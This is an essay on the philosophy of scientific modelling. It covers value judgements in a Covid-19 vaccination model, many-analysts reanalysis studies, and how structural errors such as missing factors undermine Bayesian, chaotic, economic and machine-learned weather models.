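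A decision about what to represent does seem to be neither true nor false, but people who use the resulting model usually rely on a claim that is one or the other. For example, anyone who used Kermack and McKendrick's curve to explain why the plague deaths in Bombay stopped was relying on the false claim that the seasons made no difference. Harvard and Winsberg allow for this by counting false conclusions among the harms an inadequate decision can cause. A modeller who draws conclusions from a model therefore can't dismiss criticism of its assumptions by saying that models are neither true nor false.

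People also reuse decisions about what to represent for purposes the original researchers didn't intend. Health economists often take figures for a drug's effectiveness from published trials. If a trial excluded people with other illnesses, its figure may be wrong for the patients a health service treats. In interviews that Harvard and two colleagues published in 2020, one health economist recalled making up a model and its assumptions with a colleague in a week to meet a deadline. People in a distant country were still using them, and the economist did not know whether the assumptions were right.

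### A vaccination model in British Columbia

In April 2021, Amin Adibi and two colleagues used a model to assess whether front-line workers in British Columbia, Canada, should get AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine immediately or wait. The vaccine protected against Covid-19 but in rare cases caused dangerous blood clots. The model compared the expected deaths from Covid-19 and clots under each option, and also compared the options for individuals. Adibi and colleagues concluded that the benefits of continuing to vaccinate these workers "far outweigh the risk", both for society and for individuals over 40, or over 30 in high-risk areas.

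Harvard, Winsberg and colleagues (2021) examined the first public version of the model in *Value judgments in a COVID-19 vaccination model*. The paper was partly self-criticism, since Adibi was a co-author. The model distinguished people by age, sex and whether they were front-line workers, but not by race, income, postal code, household size or specific occupation. It also left out costs and the vaccine's non-fatal side effects, such as heavy menstrual bleeding, which appeared to be more common after this vaccine.

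These omissions mattered most to people whose risks differed from the average for their age. The modellers assumed that each infected person would infect 1.15, 1.35 or 1.5 others. In northern British Columbia, the estimate that month was between 0.93 and 1.02. After ten rounds of infection, new cases would have about quadrupled at 1.15 but about halved at 0.93. Someone over 40 who lived there, worked from home and met hardly anyone could reasonably decide to wait for a different vaccine. People in crowded homes or poor neighbourhoods, by contrast, might have gained more than average from early vaccination, but the model could not show what would happen if the province gave them priority.

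The modellers used two official estimates of the risk of clots. The European Medicines Agency put it at 1 in 153,000, with a 21% chance of death if a clot occurred, and Canada's vaccine advisory committee put it at 1 in 100,000, with a 40% chance of death. These figures imply about 1.4 and 4 deaths per million people vaccinated. Readers could compare the two, but those who suspected an even higher risk could not see what would follow from it.

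Harvard and colleagues suggest that a threshold analysis, which calculates how common clots would have to be to change the decision, could have helped. Suppose someone has a 6 in a million chance of dying from Covid-19 while waiting, the vaccine would remove this risk entirely, and 40% of people with clots die. If the person cares only about the risk of death, they should take the vaccine as long as clots affect fewer than about 1 in 67,000 people, so they should take it if the rate is 1 in 100,000 and wait if it is 1 in 50,000.

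Modellers may leave out a factor such as race because they lack good data. Harvard and colleagues argue that this is still a choice, since the modellers could use poorer data or decline to build the model. That is true, but poor data can mislead people, and without a model, officials in an epidemic may have to rely on guesswork.

Harvard and colleagues propose that modellers state their value judgements in terms non-experts can understand, and involve the public both in building models and in deciding what the results show. Adibi's team had not formally worked with stakeholders. Harvard and colleagues suggest starting with people whom modellers have persistently excluded because of racism, sexism or colonialism, and they want institutions to set standards for involving the public. They do not specify which groups should take part or how much weight each should get.

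The case study shows that the model couldn't be used to answer questions that mattered to some people. It doesn't show that public involvement would have produced a better model, or that the modellers left anything out to get the result they wanted. Harvard and colleagues hypothesise that modellers who care most about total lives saved may be less likely to include factors that could discourage vaccination. There is some evidence that values influence such choices, since health economists have told interviewers that they left age and sex out of models to prevent discrimination.

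Modellers can also show how the best policy changes with people's values. *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease* does this with a simple vaccination model. It evaluates strategies against three aims: reducing illness overall, sharing the burden of illness more equally, and sharing the vaccine's side effects more equally. The outcomes of the best strategy depended on how people prioritised these aims. The public could then debate the priorities without having to agree on a single model of what matters.

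### The case for the value-free ideal

According to Elliott, most philosophers of science now reject the value-free ideal as Douglas defined it, but *Sisyphean science* (Menon and Stegenga, 2023) gives three reasons to favour it. First, values can lead scientists away from the truth. Trofim Lysenko, for example, rejected Mendelian genetics in favour of a theory he thought fitted Soviet principles better, with disastrous results for agricultural biology in the Soviet Union. Second, policy in a democracy should reflect the values of citizens rather than those of a few experts. Third, the public may trust science more if it seems free of scientists' politics, though this is an empirical claim that may not hold everywhere.

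Menon and Stegenga apply the value-free ideal only to the step from evidence to conclusion. They want scientists to remove "bifurcation points", where people with different values draw incompatible conclusions from the same evidence. *The Difference-to-Inference Model for Values in Science* (2023) proposes the maxim that scientists should strive to eliminate any difference values make to inferences about a hypothesis.

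Conclusions can differ without being incompatible. Suppose everyone's income doubles while prices stay the same. Absolute poverty, the share of people who can't afford a fixed set of goods, falls. Relative poverty, which can be measured as the share of people with less than half the median income, doesn't change. One economist may care more about whether people can afford necessities and another about inequality, but their results don't conflict unless both claim to have measured the same thing. On this view, scientists can choose a question based on their values as long as they don't use those values to decide the answer.

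The best-known objection concerns inductive risk. Evidence is never conclusive, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and this seems to depend on how bad a mistake would be. If a drug is 95% likely to be safe, someone who fears side effects may want more tests, while someone who fears the disease may accept that the drug is safe. Menon and Stegenga suggest gathering evidence until both would agree, or reporting the 95% and leaving the decision to policymakers. Hempel pointed out that even scientists who report only probabilities have to accept the statements of evidence on which those probabilities are based. Menon and Stegenga could reply that people with different values can often agree on those statements, or on a more basic description of what the scientists observed.

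These remedies also have drawbacks. More trials take time, during which patients may die, and a very cautious report may be too vague to act on. Menon and Stegenga therefore grant, for the sake of argument, that complete freedom from values is neither attainable nor desirable. They argue that scientists should still act as if it were desirable, because trying to reduce the influence of values can do good even if nobody should eliminate it. Similarly, disarmament can be worth pursuing even if world peace is impossible.

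### Choosing a question without choosing the answer

Many representational decisions fit this defence. If researchers test a drug against a placebo, count species by lineage or leave costs out of a model, they change what the result is about. People with different values can all accept the result if the researchers describe it precisely. Winsberg and Harvard, in *Scientific Models and Decision-Making*, similarly allow that modellers may leave out a factor because they think another source should cover it. For example, ordinary climate models don't include the cost of cutting emissions, but policymakers can get estimates of it elsewhere.

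The defence doesn't cover decisions that change the answer to a fixed question. Suppose two modellers want to know how many people in British Columbia would die of Covid-19 if vaccination were delayed. One is more worried about clots and assumes that each infected person infects 1.15 others, while the other is more worried about Covid-19 and assumes 1.5. If each reports a single forecast as correct, their values have led them to incompatible conclusions from the same evidence, which Menon and Stegenga want scientists to avoid. The modellers could look for better evidence about the number or, as Adibi's team did, report results for several values. Omissions can have the same effect. An epidemiologist who leaves births out of a ten-year forecast of measles cases is still answering the original question, but gets the answer wrong.

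Critics of the ideal accept part of this. Winsberg and Harvard oppose building worst-case scenarios into a model to frighten people into acting, because policymakers need models to work out which actions would be best.

Other conclusions are broader than the question the modellers studied. Adibi and colleagues mainly compared deaths, but they concluded that "the benefits far outweigh the risk", which depends on what counts as a benefit. If they had written only that early vaccination would prevent more deaths than it caused, people worried about other side effects could have agreed and still had a reason to refuse the vaccine.

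The defence is hardest to sustain when people can predict the answer as they choose the question. They can't always do this. Winsberg imagines scientists in 1925 deciding whether to fund research on smoking and cancer. The research would probably make them more or less confident that smoking causes cancer, but they couldn't predict which. By contrast, Harvard and Winsberg cite Light and Lexchin's argument that drug companies design trials to hide side effects by keeping the trials short, recording only some side effects and excluding patients with other illnesses.

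If a side effect usually takes a year to appear, a company could run ten three-month trials and truthfully report each time that it found none. Menon and Stegenga could say that "no side effects within three months" is a value-free conclusion, and that anyone who infers that the drug is safe for long-term use has made a mistake. That is correct, but doctors would still need evidence from a longer trial to treat their patients, however carefully they interpreted the ten short ones.

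## What happens when many teams model the same data

Researchers with no stake in the answer can also draw different conclusions from the same evidence. To find out how often this happens, scientists have given many teams the same data and question and compared the results. The teams mostly use statistical models that estimate how one quantity changes with another while holding other recorded factors constant. Among other things, the teams have to choose which factors to include, and they often choose differently.

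### One hundred published claims

Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, covered the widest range of topics. They took one claim from each of 100 studies published between 2009 and 2018, and gave each paper and its data to at least five analysts, who each reported a single main result. In all, 457 analysts carried out 504 reanalyses. The organisers had already removed any study that failed a check of whether applying the published method to the data gave the published result.

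Of the reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All of a study's analysts agreed with the original conclusion in 34 of the 100 studies, and more than half did in 80. The share of studies with full agreement depends on how many analysts looked at each one. If every analyst had an independent 74% chance of agreeing, five analysts would all agree about 22% of the time. The actual figure of 34% suggests that disagreement was concentrated in some studies, but full agreement would probably have been rarer with ten analysts per study.

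The sizes of the effects varied more than the conclusions. Aczel and colleagues compared them using Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. For men's heights, with a standard deviation of about 7 cm, a d of 0.05 is a difference of about a third of a centimetre. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect, and 57% came within 0.20. Some of this spread may be artificial, because converting the results of different statistical tests into d requires assumptions that don't always hold.

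Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no more likely to match the original results. The type of study seemed to matter more. Nearly half of the conclusions from experiments survived every reanalysis, compared with less than a third of those from observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without intervening. Aczel and colleagues hypothesise that this may be because experimenters who assign people to groups at random have fewer other factors to adjust for.

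### Football, immigration and blue tits

With only about five analysts per dataset, it is hard to see which choices caused the differences. Earlier studies gave one or two datasets to many more teams.

In *Many Analysts, One Data Set*, Silberzahn and colleagues (2018) gave 29 teams the same data on about 2,000 men playing in four European football leagues and asked whether referees are more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios between 0.89 and 2.93, with a median of 1.31. A ratio above 1 means that darker-skinned players had higher odds of a red card. If players with very light skin are sent off in 4 of every 1,000 games, the lowest estimate implies 3.6 for players with very dark skin, the median 5.2 and the highest 11.6. Twenty teams found a statistically significant positive effect (one too large to attribute easily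 to chance), and nine did not.

Analysts' expertise and prior beliefs did not readily explain the spread. However, *Marital status and risk of cardiovascular disease*, a similar study in epidemiology, mentions a later finding that the football results varied less among analysts whose peers had more confidence in them.

Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, tried to find out why results vary between teams. They asked 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and health care, using surveys from 31 countries. The 71 teams that obtained numerical results ran 1,253 models. A quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. Some teams drew a separate conclusion for each of two measures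 of immigration, so there were 89 conclusions in total. Teams rejected the hypothesis in 54 of these, supported it in 23 and judged that the data couldn't test it in 12.

The organisers catalogued 166 decisions and characteristics of the teams, and used the 107 that at least three teams shared to try to explain the results. The research design explained 2.6% of the variance in the estimates (a measure of their spread) and the researchers' characteristics explained at most 1.2%, which left over 95% unexplained. When only differences between teams were counted, and not differences between one team's own models, 82% of the variance was unexplained.

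These figures are surprising because teams that run the same model on the same data get the same number, so all the differences must come from something the teams did. One reason the catalogue explains so little may be that the effect of one choice depends on another. Suppose that dropping Eastern Europe raises the estimate by 0.02 for teams that measure immigrants' share of the population, and lowers it by 0.02 for teams that measure the yearly change in that share. If half the models use each measure, the average effect is zero, and dropping Eastern Europe seems to explain nothing. Breznau and colleagues searched for pairs of choices like this, but had too few cases to include more than seven pairs at once. They also left out 59 decisions that only one or two teams had made. The unexplained share therefore partly reflects how they modelled the teams, and doesn't show that the teams' choices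 were unimportant.

The spread was also small in absolute terms. In *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes*, Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele (2023) point out that 90% of the estimates were within 0.037 standard deviations of zero, while statisticians usually call an effect of 0.2 small. With tens of thousands of survey responses, even a tiny estimate can be statistically significant. Most teams agreed that the effect was close to zero, even though they disagreed about its direction and significance. This is a good reason not to call the variation "massive", but someone who read only one team's conclusion could still have been told that the hypothesis was right or that it was wrong.

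Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Same data, different analysts*, found a similar problem in biology. They recruited 174 teams to analyse two unpublished datasets. Teams used the first to test whether blue tit nestlings grow less when they have more siblings. On average they clearly do, but individual results ranged from large negative effects to a few significant positive ones. Teams used the second to test how grass cover affects the number of eucalyptus seedlings. The average effect was close to zero, although about a third of the results were significant in one direction or the other. The teams included very different variables, but neither these differences nor peer reviewers' ratings were strongly related to how far a team's result was from the average.

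### Which choices leave something out

None of these studies reliably divides the spread between different kinds of choice, but we can see how each kind could change a result.

The 29 football analyses used 21 different combinations of other factors, such as a player's position. Suppose that defenders are sent off in 6 of every 1,000 games and attackers in 3, whatever their skin tone. If 60% of dark-skinned players and 40% of light-skinned players are defenders, and the rest are attackers, the overall rates are 4.8 and 4.2 per 1,000 games. A team that chooses to ignore position will find that dark-skinned players get 14% more red cards, but the difference disappears if the team includes it.

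Dropping cases involves a closure assumption about people, just as leaving out position involves one about causes. In the football data, skin-tone ratings or other details were missing for 483 players. An analyst who drops these players but draws a conclusion about all players is assuming that the relationship between skin tone and red cards was the same among those dropped.

Defining the outcome usually means choosing concepts. The immigration teams had six survey questions about different policies, and could analyse them separately or combine them. They could also reduce a graded answer to yes or no. If "definitely" and "probably" both count as support, the model won't show that immigration makes people less enthusiastic about pensions unless they stop supporting them altogether.

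The statistical form of a model is more a matter of technique. Analysts can estimate the same relationship with different formulas or software, and may choose the ones they know. In the epidemiology study, the only two analysts who used a certain type of regression worked at the same institute. But some technical choices also affect what a model ignores. The immigration data contained at most 155 combinations of country and survey year, and everybody surveyed in the same country and year shared the same immigration figures. Treating each person as independent evidence about immigration ignores this and makes the result look much more certain than it is. Some teams adjusted for this grouping and others didn't, so they could disagree about statistical significance even if their estimates were identical.

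Mistakes also add to the spread in results, separately from decisions about what to ignore and choices of technique. Some of the immigration teams changed their results after the organisers found errors in their code or found that it didn't run the model they had intended.

### Whether the teams answered the same question

The sociologists Katrin Auspurg and Josef Brüderl argue that the football results varied so much because the question was vague. They found at least four interpretations of it in the teams' reports. Some teams compared how often dark-skinned and light-skinned players got red cards. Most tried to measure discrimination by holding constant other things that affect red cards, such as a player's position. Others looked for whatever best predicted red cards, and still others tried unusual methods to see what they would find.

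Auspurg and Brüderl then limited the question to discrimination and ran 486 models. They varied whether and how each model included age, height, weight, position, club or country, and the share of games won. The median odds ratio was 1.28, close to the original 1.31, but the standard deviation fell from 0.45 to 0.06. Every estimate was above 1, and 68% were statistically significant.

Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, makes the same objection to the immigration study. The teams had two measures of immigration and six of policy support, so they were testing at least 12 hypotheses, and Engzell thinks it would have been remarkable if the results had not varied. Much of the variation was between models run by the same team. *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates* leaves the study out of a comparison of such projects because it was unclear which estimate should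 represent each team.

The objection is correct about what the spread means. In the example with defenders, a team that reports a 14% difference and a team that reports none could both be right, because they are measuring different things. The gap between their results doesn't show uncertainty about how biased referees are.

But fixing the question is itself a decision about what to represent, so the objection doesn't show that modelling choices matter less than the original studies suggested. Suppose coaches put dark-skinned players in defence because of a stereotype. We should hold position constant if we are interested only in referees, but doing so removes part of what we want to measure if we are interested in how discrimination in football leads to red cards. The data don't determine which question to ask. For someone studying the effects of representational decisions, Auspurg and Brüderl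 have mostly restated the finding, though in a more useful form, since readers can examine a choice more easily when it is part of the question.

Some choices also remain after the question is fixed. Auspurg and Brüderl were unsure whether to include a player's club. A club might teach its players to be aggressive, which would be a reason to hold the club constant. But getting into a top club might depend on both discrimination and a player's ability to avoid red cards, and then holding the club constant would distort the result. Including the club lowered the odds ratio by about 0.12 on average. Their 486 models covered only the choices they considered reasonable, and left out differences due to coding errors or data preparation.

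The newest study provides some evidence that vagueness isn't the whole explanation. Aczel and colleagues used only claims that they could match to a single statistical result in the original paper, and the analysts could read the paper to see what its authors meant. A quarter of the reanalyses still reached a different conclusion. But the claims were in ordinary scientific language, so analysts could still interpret them differently, and the study couldn't measure how often they did.

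### Politics and the choice of model

The immigration teams had stated their views on immigration law before they began, and Breznau and colleagues found that these views didn't explain the results. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the same results and disagreed. They argued that the earlier analysis had hidden the effect of ideology by holding the teams' modelling choices constant, since ideology could work through those choices. By their estimate, teams that favoured immigration found effects 0.085 higher than teams that opposed it, and five design decisions accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. (This is compatible with the design explaining only 2.6% of the variance, because the gap between the groups was a small part of the total spread.)

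The evidence for this is weak. The difference between the groups' raw averages was only 0.033, and it grew mainly when Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the researchers' academic disciplines. Few of the teams opposed immigration. *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings* (Auspurg and Brüderl, 2026) reports that a coding error effectively excluded 80 data points from four teams that contradicted the hypothesis, and that the effect is no longer significant once the error is corrected. In *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, Borjas and Breznau deny that there was an error and stand by their conclusions. Both sides use the same data but disagree about how to code one variable, how to define the outcome and how much weight to give each model.

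### Why agreement is not accuracy

These experiments can't show which team was right, because they used real data and nobody knows the true answer. An unusual result might come from the only team that noticed a problem. Organisers could test accuracy by using simulated data, for which they set the true answer themselves.

Teams can also agree and all be wrong. None of Auspurg and Brüderl's 486 models included exactly how many minutes each player spent on the pitch, because the data didn't contain it. Auspurg and Brüderl calculated that the effect of skin tone would stop being significant after accounting for an omitted factor with a correlation of only about 0.1 with skin tone and 0.05 with red cards. They thought it fairly likely that such factors existed and that the apparent bias would vanish if analysts could include them.

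Giving every team the same data also hides the effect of choices researchers make when collecting data. If the 29 teams in the football study had gathered their own data, some might have recorded minutes played or the seriousness of each foul, and their results could have differed for that reason too.

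## How missing factors make models fail

The football analysts' data did not include how many minutes each player spent on the pitch. More data of the same kind, with ten times as many red cards, would have made their estimates more precise, but any bias from the missing minutes would have stayed the same size.

Structural error comes from a model's form, such as a missing factor or a wrong equation, and not from wrong parameter values. An epidemiologist who starts with the wrong β in the SIR model can correct it as more case reports come in. But even ten more years of reports won't make the model forecast the next measles epidemic, because its equations leave out births and no values of β and γ can make up for that. More data sometimes cures structural error too, because the epidemiologist might respond to the reports by writing a different model.

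### A coin outside the model

Suppose that a coin lands heads half the time, but a learner's model allows only two possibilities: it lands heads 30% of the time, or 60%. The learner gives them equal probability at first and then updates by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by how much more probable one of them makes each observation. Heads is twice as probable under 60% as under 30%, so each head doubles the odds in favour of 60%. Each tail multiplies them by 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. In a typical 100 tosses, with 50 heads and 50 tails, the odds in favour of 60% become:

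(0.6/0.3)^50 × (0.4/0.7)^50 ≈ 794 to 1

The learner is now 99.9% sure of something false. After 1,000 tosses with 500 heads, the odds are about 10^29 to 1. An unusual run can favour 30% instead, but that takes 44 heads or fewer in 100 tosses, which has a probability of about 14%. If the learner takes bets, the mistake will lose it money. A learner sure of 60% heads would consider it fair to pay £2.50 for a winning £1 bet on tails, so gamblers would get back £1.25 on average for every pound they bet.

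The statistician Robert Berk proved a general version of this result in 1966. If the truth is not among the hypotheses, belief settles on the closest one, provided that one is closer than all the others. For a coin that really lands heads with probability p, the distance to a hypothesis that gives heads a probability of q is:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This quantity, called relative entropy, is 0.020 for the 60% hypothesis and 0.087 for the 30% one. The difference, 0.067, is the average amount that each toss adds to the logarithm of the odds in favour of 60%. Over 100 tosses that adds up to about 6.7, which multiplies the odds by e^6.7, or roughly 800. If the two hypotheses were 40% and 60%, they would be equally close to the truth, and the learner would keep switching between them. Ten more heads than tails would give odds of 58 to 1 for 60%, and ten more tails than heads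 later on would give the same odds for 40%.

The closest hypothesis can still be badly wrong about rare events, because relative entropy is an average over everything that happens. Suppose it rains in a town on 40% of days and there is an earthquake on one day in 1,000, and a learner has only two hypotheses. The first is right about rain but puts earthquakes at one day in 10,000, and the second is right about earthquakes but puts rain at 50% of days. Their relative entropies from the truth are about 0.001 and 0.020, so the learner would settle on the first, which underestimates earthquakes by a factor of ten.

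### Small worlds and unlisted possibilities

Leonard Savage, who set out the classic theory of rational decisions in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), knew that nobody can consider everything at once. In his best-known example, a cook making an omelette has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth. The world has two possible states, one in which the sixth egg is good and one in which it is rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Savage called a simplified problem like this a small world.

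Savage's small worlds merge possibilities without dropping any. "Rotten" covers every way an egg can be bad, so the cook leaves out details but still allows for whatever happens. The coin model does drop possibilities, and Bayes' rule can't bring them back. The probabilities it assigns to biases of 30% and 60% add up to 1, so a bias of 50% has a probability of zero, which no number of tosses can raise.

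The learner could reserve some probability for "something else". But applying Bayes' rule requires the probability of heads if something else is true, and the phrase doesn't specify one. The learner could supply it by spreading the reserved probability evenly over every bias from 0 to 100%. This works well for the coin, since after 500 heads in 1,000 tosses the evidence favours the spread-out hypothesis over 60% by about 29 million to 1. But the spread-out hypothesis still leaves out the possibility that someone swaps the coin for another halfway through.

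A probability calculated inside a model depends on the model being right. In *Escape from model land*, Thompson and Smith advise basing decisions on best estimates of real-world quantities instead of the best values within an imperfect simulation. Suppose a model puts the chance of a flood at 1%, but an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model is seriously wrong, in which case the chance of a flood would be 20%. The engineer's overall figure is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. The model can't supply the 10% or the 20%, so the engineer has to judge them from other evidence, such as how well similar models have done.

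### A pond with a slightly wrong equation

The coin model was wrong by at least ten percentage points. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of his Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) argued that a tiny error can be just as harmful. They claim that even the slightest structural error in a nonlinear model compromises its ability to produce probabilities people can act on. A model is nonlinear, roughly, if its output doesn't change in proportion to its input.

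Their example is a pond of fish. Let ρ be the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. An apprentice forecasts each week's density from the last with an equation called the logistic map:

next ρ = 4ρ(1 − ρ)

A demon who knows everything also knows the true law, which can be written as:

next ρ = 4ρ(1 − ρ) × [0.98 + 0.08ρ(1 − ρ)]

The part in square brackets is always between 0.98 and 1, and the two equations never differ by more than 0.005 after one week. But if both start from a density of 0.3, the gap soon grows:

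| Week | Apprentice's forecast | True density |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.448 | 0.345 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.347 |

In the logistic map, errors roughly double each week on average, so an error of 0.005 can grow to more than 0.6 in seven weeks.

Small errors in the starting density grow in the same way (the butterfly effect). Forecasters deal with these errors by running a model from many slightly different starting points and reporting how often each outcome occurs. Frigg and colleagues tested whether this method also protects against a wrong equation. They ran 1,024 starting densities clustered around the true one through both equations and counted how many ended up in each of 32 equal ranges.

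The two sets of results overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. The apprentice gave high probabilities to densities that didn't occur and low probabilities to the one that did. When Frigg and colleagues repeated the test with 2,048 random clusters, the eight-week forecasts agreed in about a quarter of cases. In almost half, they were about as far apart as in the original example.

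Even at four weeks, relying on the model's forecasts loses money. In the story, the apprentice opens a casino that takes bets on the density four weeks ahead and pays £1 divided by the model's probability on a winning £1 bet. If the model gives a range of densities a probability of 1/64 and the true probability is 1/16, a £1 bet pays £64 one time in 16, or £4 on average. Nine gamblers who knew only the casino's odds each bet a tenth of their money per round on outcomes within a certain band of odds. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had multiplied their money at least tenfold. In 2,048 repeats, no casino with £1 million lasted more than about 40 rounds.

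Frigg and colleagues use the name "hawkmoth effect" for the damage that small structural errors can do. They think anyone who makes predictions with a nonlinear model should have to show that the model is structurally stable, meaning roughly that a small change to its equations changes its behaviour only a little. Mathematicians have proved that many systems are not structurally stable. Frigg and colleagues grant that these theorems make it plausible, but do not prove, that such models give misleading probabilities.

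Winsberg and Goodwin (2016), in *The adventures of climate science in the sweet land of idle arguments*, replied that the case against climate models relies on a limited analogy with the pond. One difference is that climate scientists mostly ask how average conditions will change as greenhouse gases build up, not what the weather will be on a particular day. Even in the pond, the two equations gave distributions that grew more similar again by weeks 16 and 32, when the starting density hardly mattered. Frigg and colleagues answer that this needn't happen in other systems, especially one like the climate, whose long-run behaviour is changing.

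Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2017), in *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, objected to the mathematics. A system is structurally stable only if every nearby equation behaves in qualitatively the same way, so a single exception makes it unstable, even if nearly all the other equations would give excellent forecasts. The solar system is not structurally stable, but astronomers predict it very well. The theorems also don't cover the logistic map, because they require each value to have only one possible predecessor, and in the map densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

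Nabergall and colleagues also deny that the two pond equations are close in any useful sense. They prove that we can scale down any bounded function and add it to an equation like the apprentice's, keeping the error after one step as small as we like. Some of the resulting equations behave very differently from the original and others hardly differ, so finding one that behaves very differently is no evidence about the errors scientists usually make.

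A pond with slower-breeding fish supports this objection. If we replace the 4 with 2.5 in both equations, the apprentice predicts that the density will settle at 0.6, and it actually settles at 0.5997. The slower pond is just as nonlinear and has the same correction in square brackets, but the error is harmless because the system isn't chaotic. Nonlinearity alone therefore doesn't ruin a forecast, so the original claim is too broad.

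Nabergall and colleagues accept that structural error can be serious and that it is the main source of growing error in weather forecasts. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012, the main European weather model predicted that it would hit New York, while the American one predicted that it would head out to sea. The difference between the models mattered more than uncertainty about the starting conditions. Nabergall and colleagues conclude that scientists have to examine the evidence for each model and each use of it.

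In *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, Frigg and Smith (2022) argue that these criticisms fail and that structural error limits in principle what an unstable model can predict. The pond example shows that a model can be nearly perfect one week ahead and badly misleading eight weeks ahead, but not how often this happens. Weather forecasters can find out by comparing thousands of past forecasts with what happened. Nobody can do this yet for detailed local projections of the climate in the 2090s. Frigg and colleagues single out these projections for criticism, but stress that their argument casts no doubt on human-caused climate change.

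### Economies without banks

Before the 2008 financial crisis, most of the main models central banks used to forecast the economy did not include banks. Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters published the best-known model of this type in 2007. It describes households, firms and a central bank, and they fitted it to seven series of US data for 1966 to 2004, including output, wages and inflation. All the households are alike, and borrowers always repay. The interest rate people face can rise above the central bank's rate, but only because of random shocks from outside the model, not because of anything lenders or borrowers do.

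Economists had reasons for leaving debt and bank failures out of their models. One person's debt is another person's asset, so the two cancel out in a model where all households are identical. Few recessions in rich countries since the Second World War had started with failing banks. Economists did know how to include default, because Ben Bernanke, Mark Gertler and Simon Gilchrist had published a model with it in 1999, but most central banks left it out of their main models.

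Debts don't cancel out so neatly when savers lend to borrowers through banks. Suppose a bank has made £100 of loans, using £95 from depositors and £5 of its own capital. If £3 of the loans go bad, its capital falls to £2. If the bank can't raise more capital and wants to keep its loans at 20 times its capital, it has to cut them to £40. A 3% loss has led to a 60% cut in lending, which can bankrupt firms that did nothing wrong. In a model without banks, the same loss only makes some households poorer and others richer.

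Jean-Claude Trichet, then president of the European Central Bank, said in 2010 that during the crisis "we felt abandoned by conventional tools". Charles Goodhart, a former Bank of England adviser, objected that models without default leave out the reason banks matter. Olivier Blanchard, the chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, wrote in *Where Danger Lurks* (2014) that economists had come to think of the economy as roughly linear and naturally returning to normal after a shock. He thought they had paid too little attention to "dark corners", where a small shock can have very large effects.

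Economists then added what was missing. In 2011, Gertler and Peter Karadi published a model in which banks can lend only a certain multiple of their own capital. In 2015, Marco Del Negro, Marc Giannoni and Frank Schorfheide tested whether including default in a model would have improved forecasts during the crisis. They added it to a model like Smets and Wouters's, using methods available before 2008. They gave the model data up to late 2008, including the extra interest that risky firms had to pay, which had just jumped. The model forecast a sharp fall in output and a small, drawn-out fall in inflation, which is roughly what happened.

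This is good evidence that default belonged in the model, but not that the model could have predicted the crisis, because the jump in interest rates was already in the data. Del Negro and colleagues later found that the version with default forecast better during financial turmoil and worse in calm periods. Someone comparing the two versions in the calm years before 2007 might well have preferred the one without default, which failed soon afterwards.

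### Storms missing from the training data

If an economic model leaves out banks, a reader can see that from its equations. Machine-learned weather models have no such equations to inspect. They are neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, and most of them learn from ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of the world's past weather. Their omissions depend largely on which kinds of weather did not occur in the years they learned from.

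Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created such a gap on purpose in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* They trained one version of the weather model FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015. They trained a second version on the same data without any moment when a tropical cyclone of roughly Category 3 or above (Category 5 is the strongest) was active anywhere, which removed a quarter of the data. To check that having less data wasn't itself the problem, they trained a third version with a quarter of the data removed at random but all the strong storms kept. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

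The versions trained with strong storms forecast the new ones fairly well, though they tended to make them too weak. The version trained without strong storms failed. Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower, and Sun and colleagues counted a storm as Category 5 if its pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. This version's forecasts hardly went below 980. If a storm was already stronger than anything in the training data when the forecast began, this version predicted that it would weaken.

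These mistakes are dangerous because people might not evacuate for a storm that forecasters expect to be moderate. The usual tests didn't reveal the problem because all three versions were about equally accurate on average across the world's weather. Rare storms hardly affect an average, just as earthquakes hardly affected the choice of hypothesis in the imaginary town.

Sun and colleagues also removed the strong storms from only one ocean at a time. The model could then forecast some Category 5 storms in that ocean, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics had not helped in the same way. These systems have different causes, and their winds are less closely tied to their pressure.

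Two weather models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast Dubai's record rainfall of April 2024 five days ahead, possibly because they had learned from storms in other regions. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) report that rainfall averaged over the area around the city peaked at 60 mm in 12 hours. The models forecast more than 50 mm, although the most in their training data for that area was 33 mm. The training data also contained similar storms elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues found signs that the models had learned from those storms, and no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker rain near Dubai.

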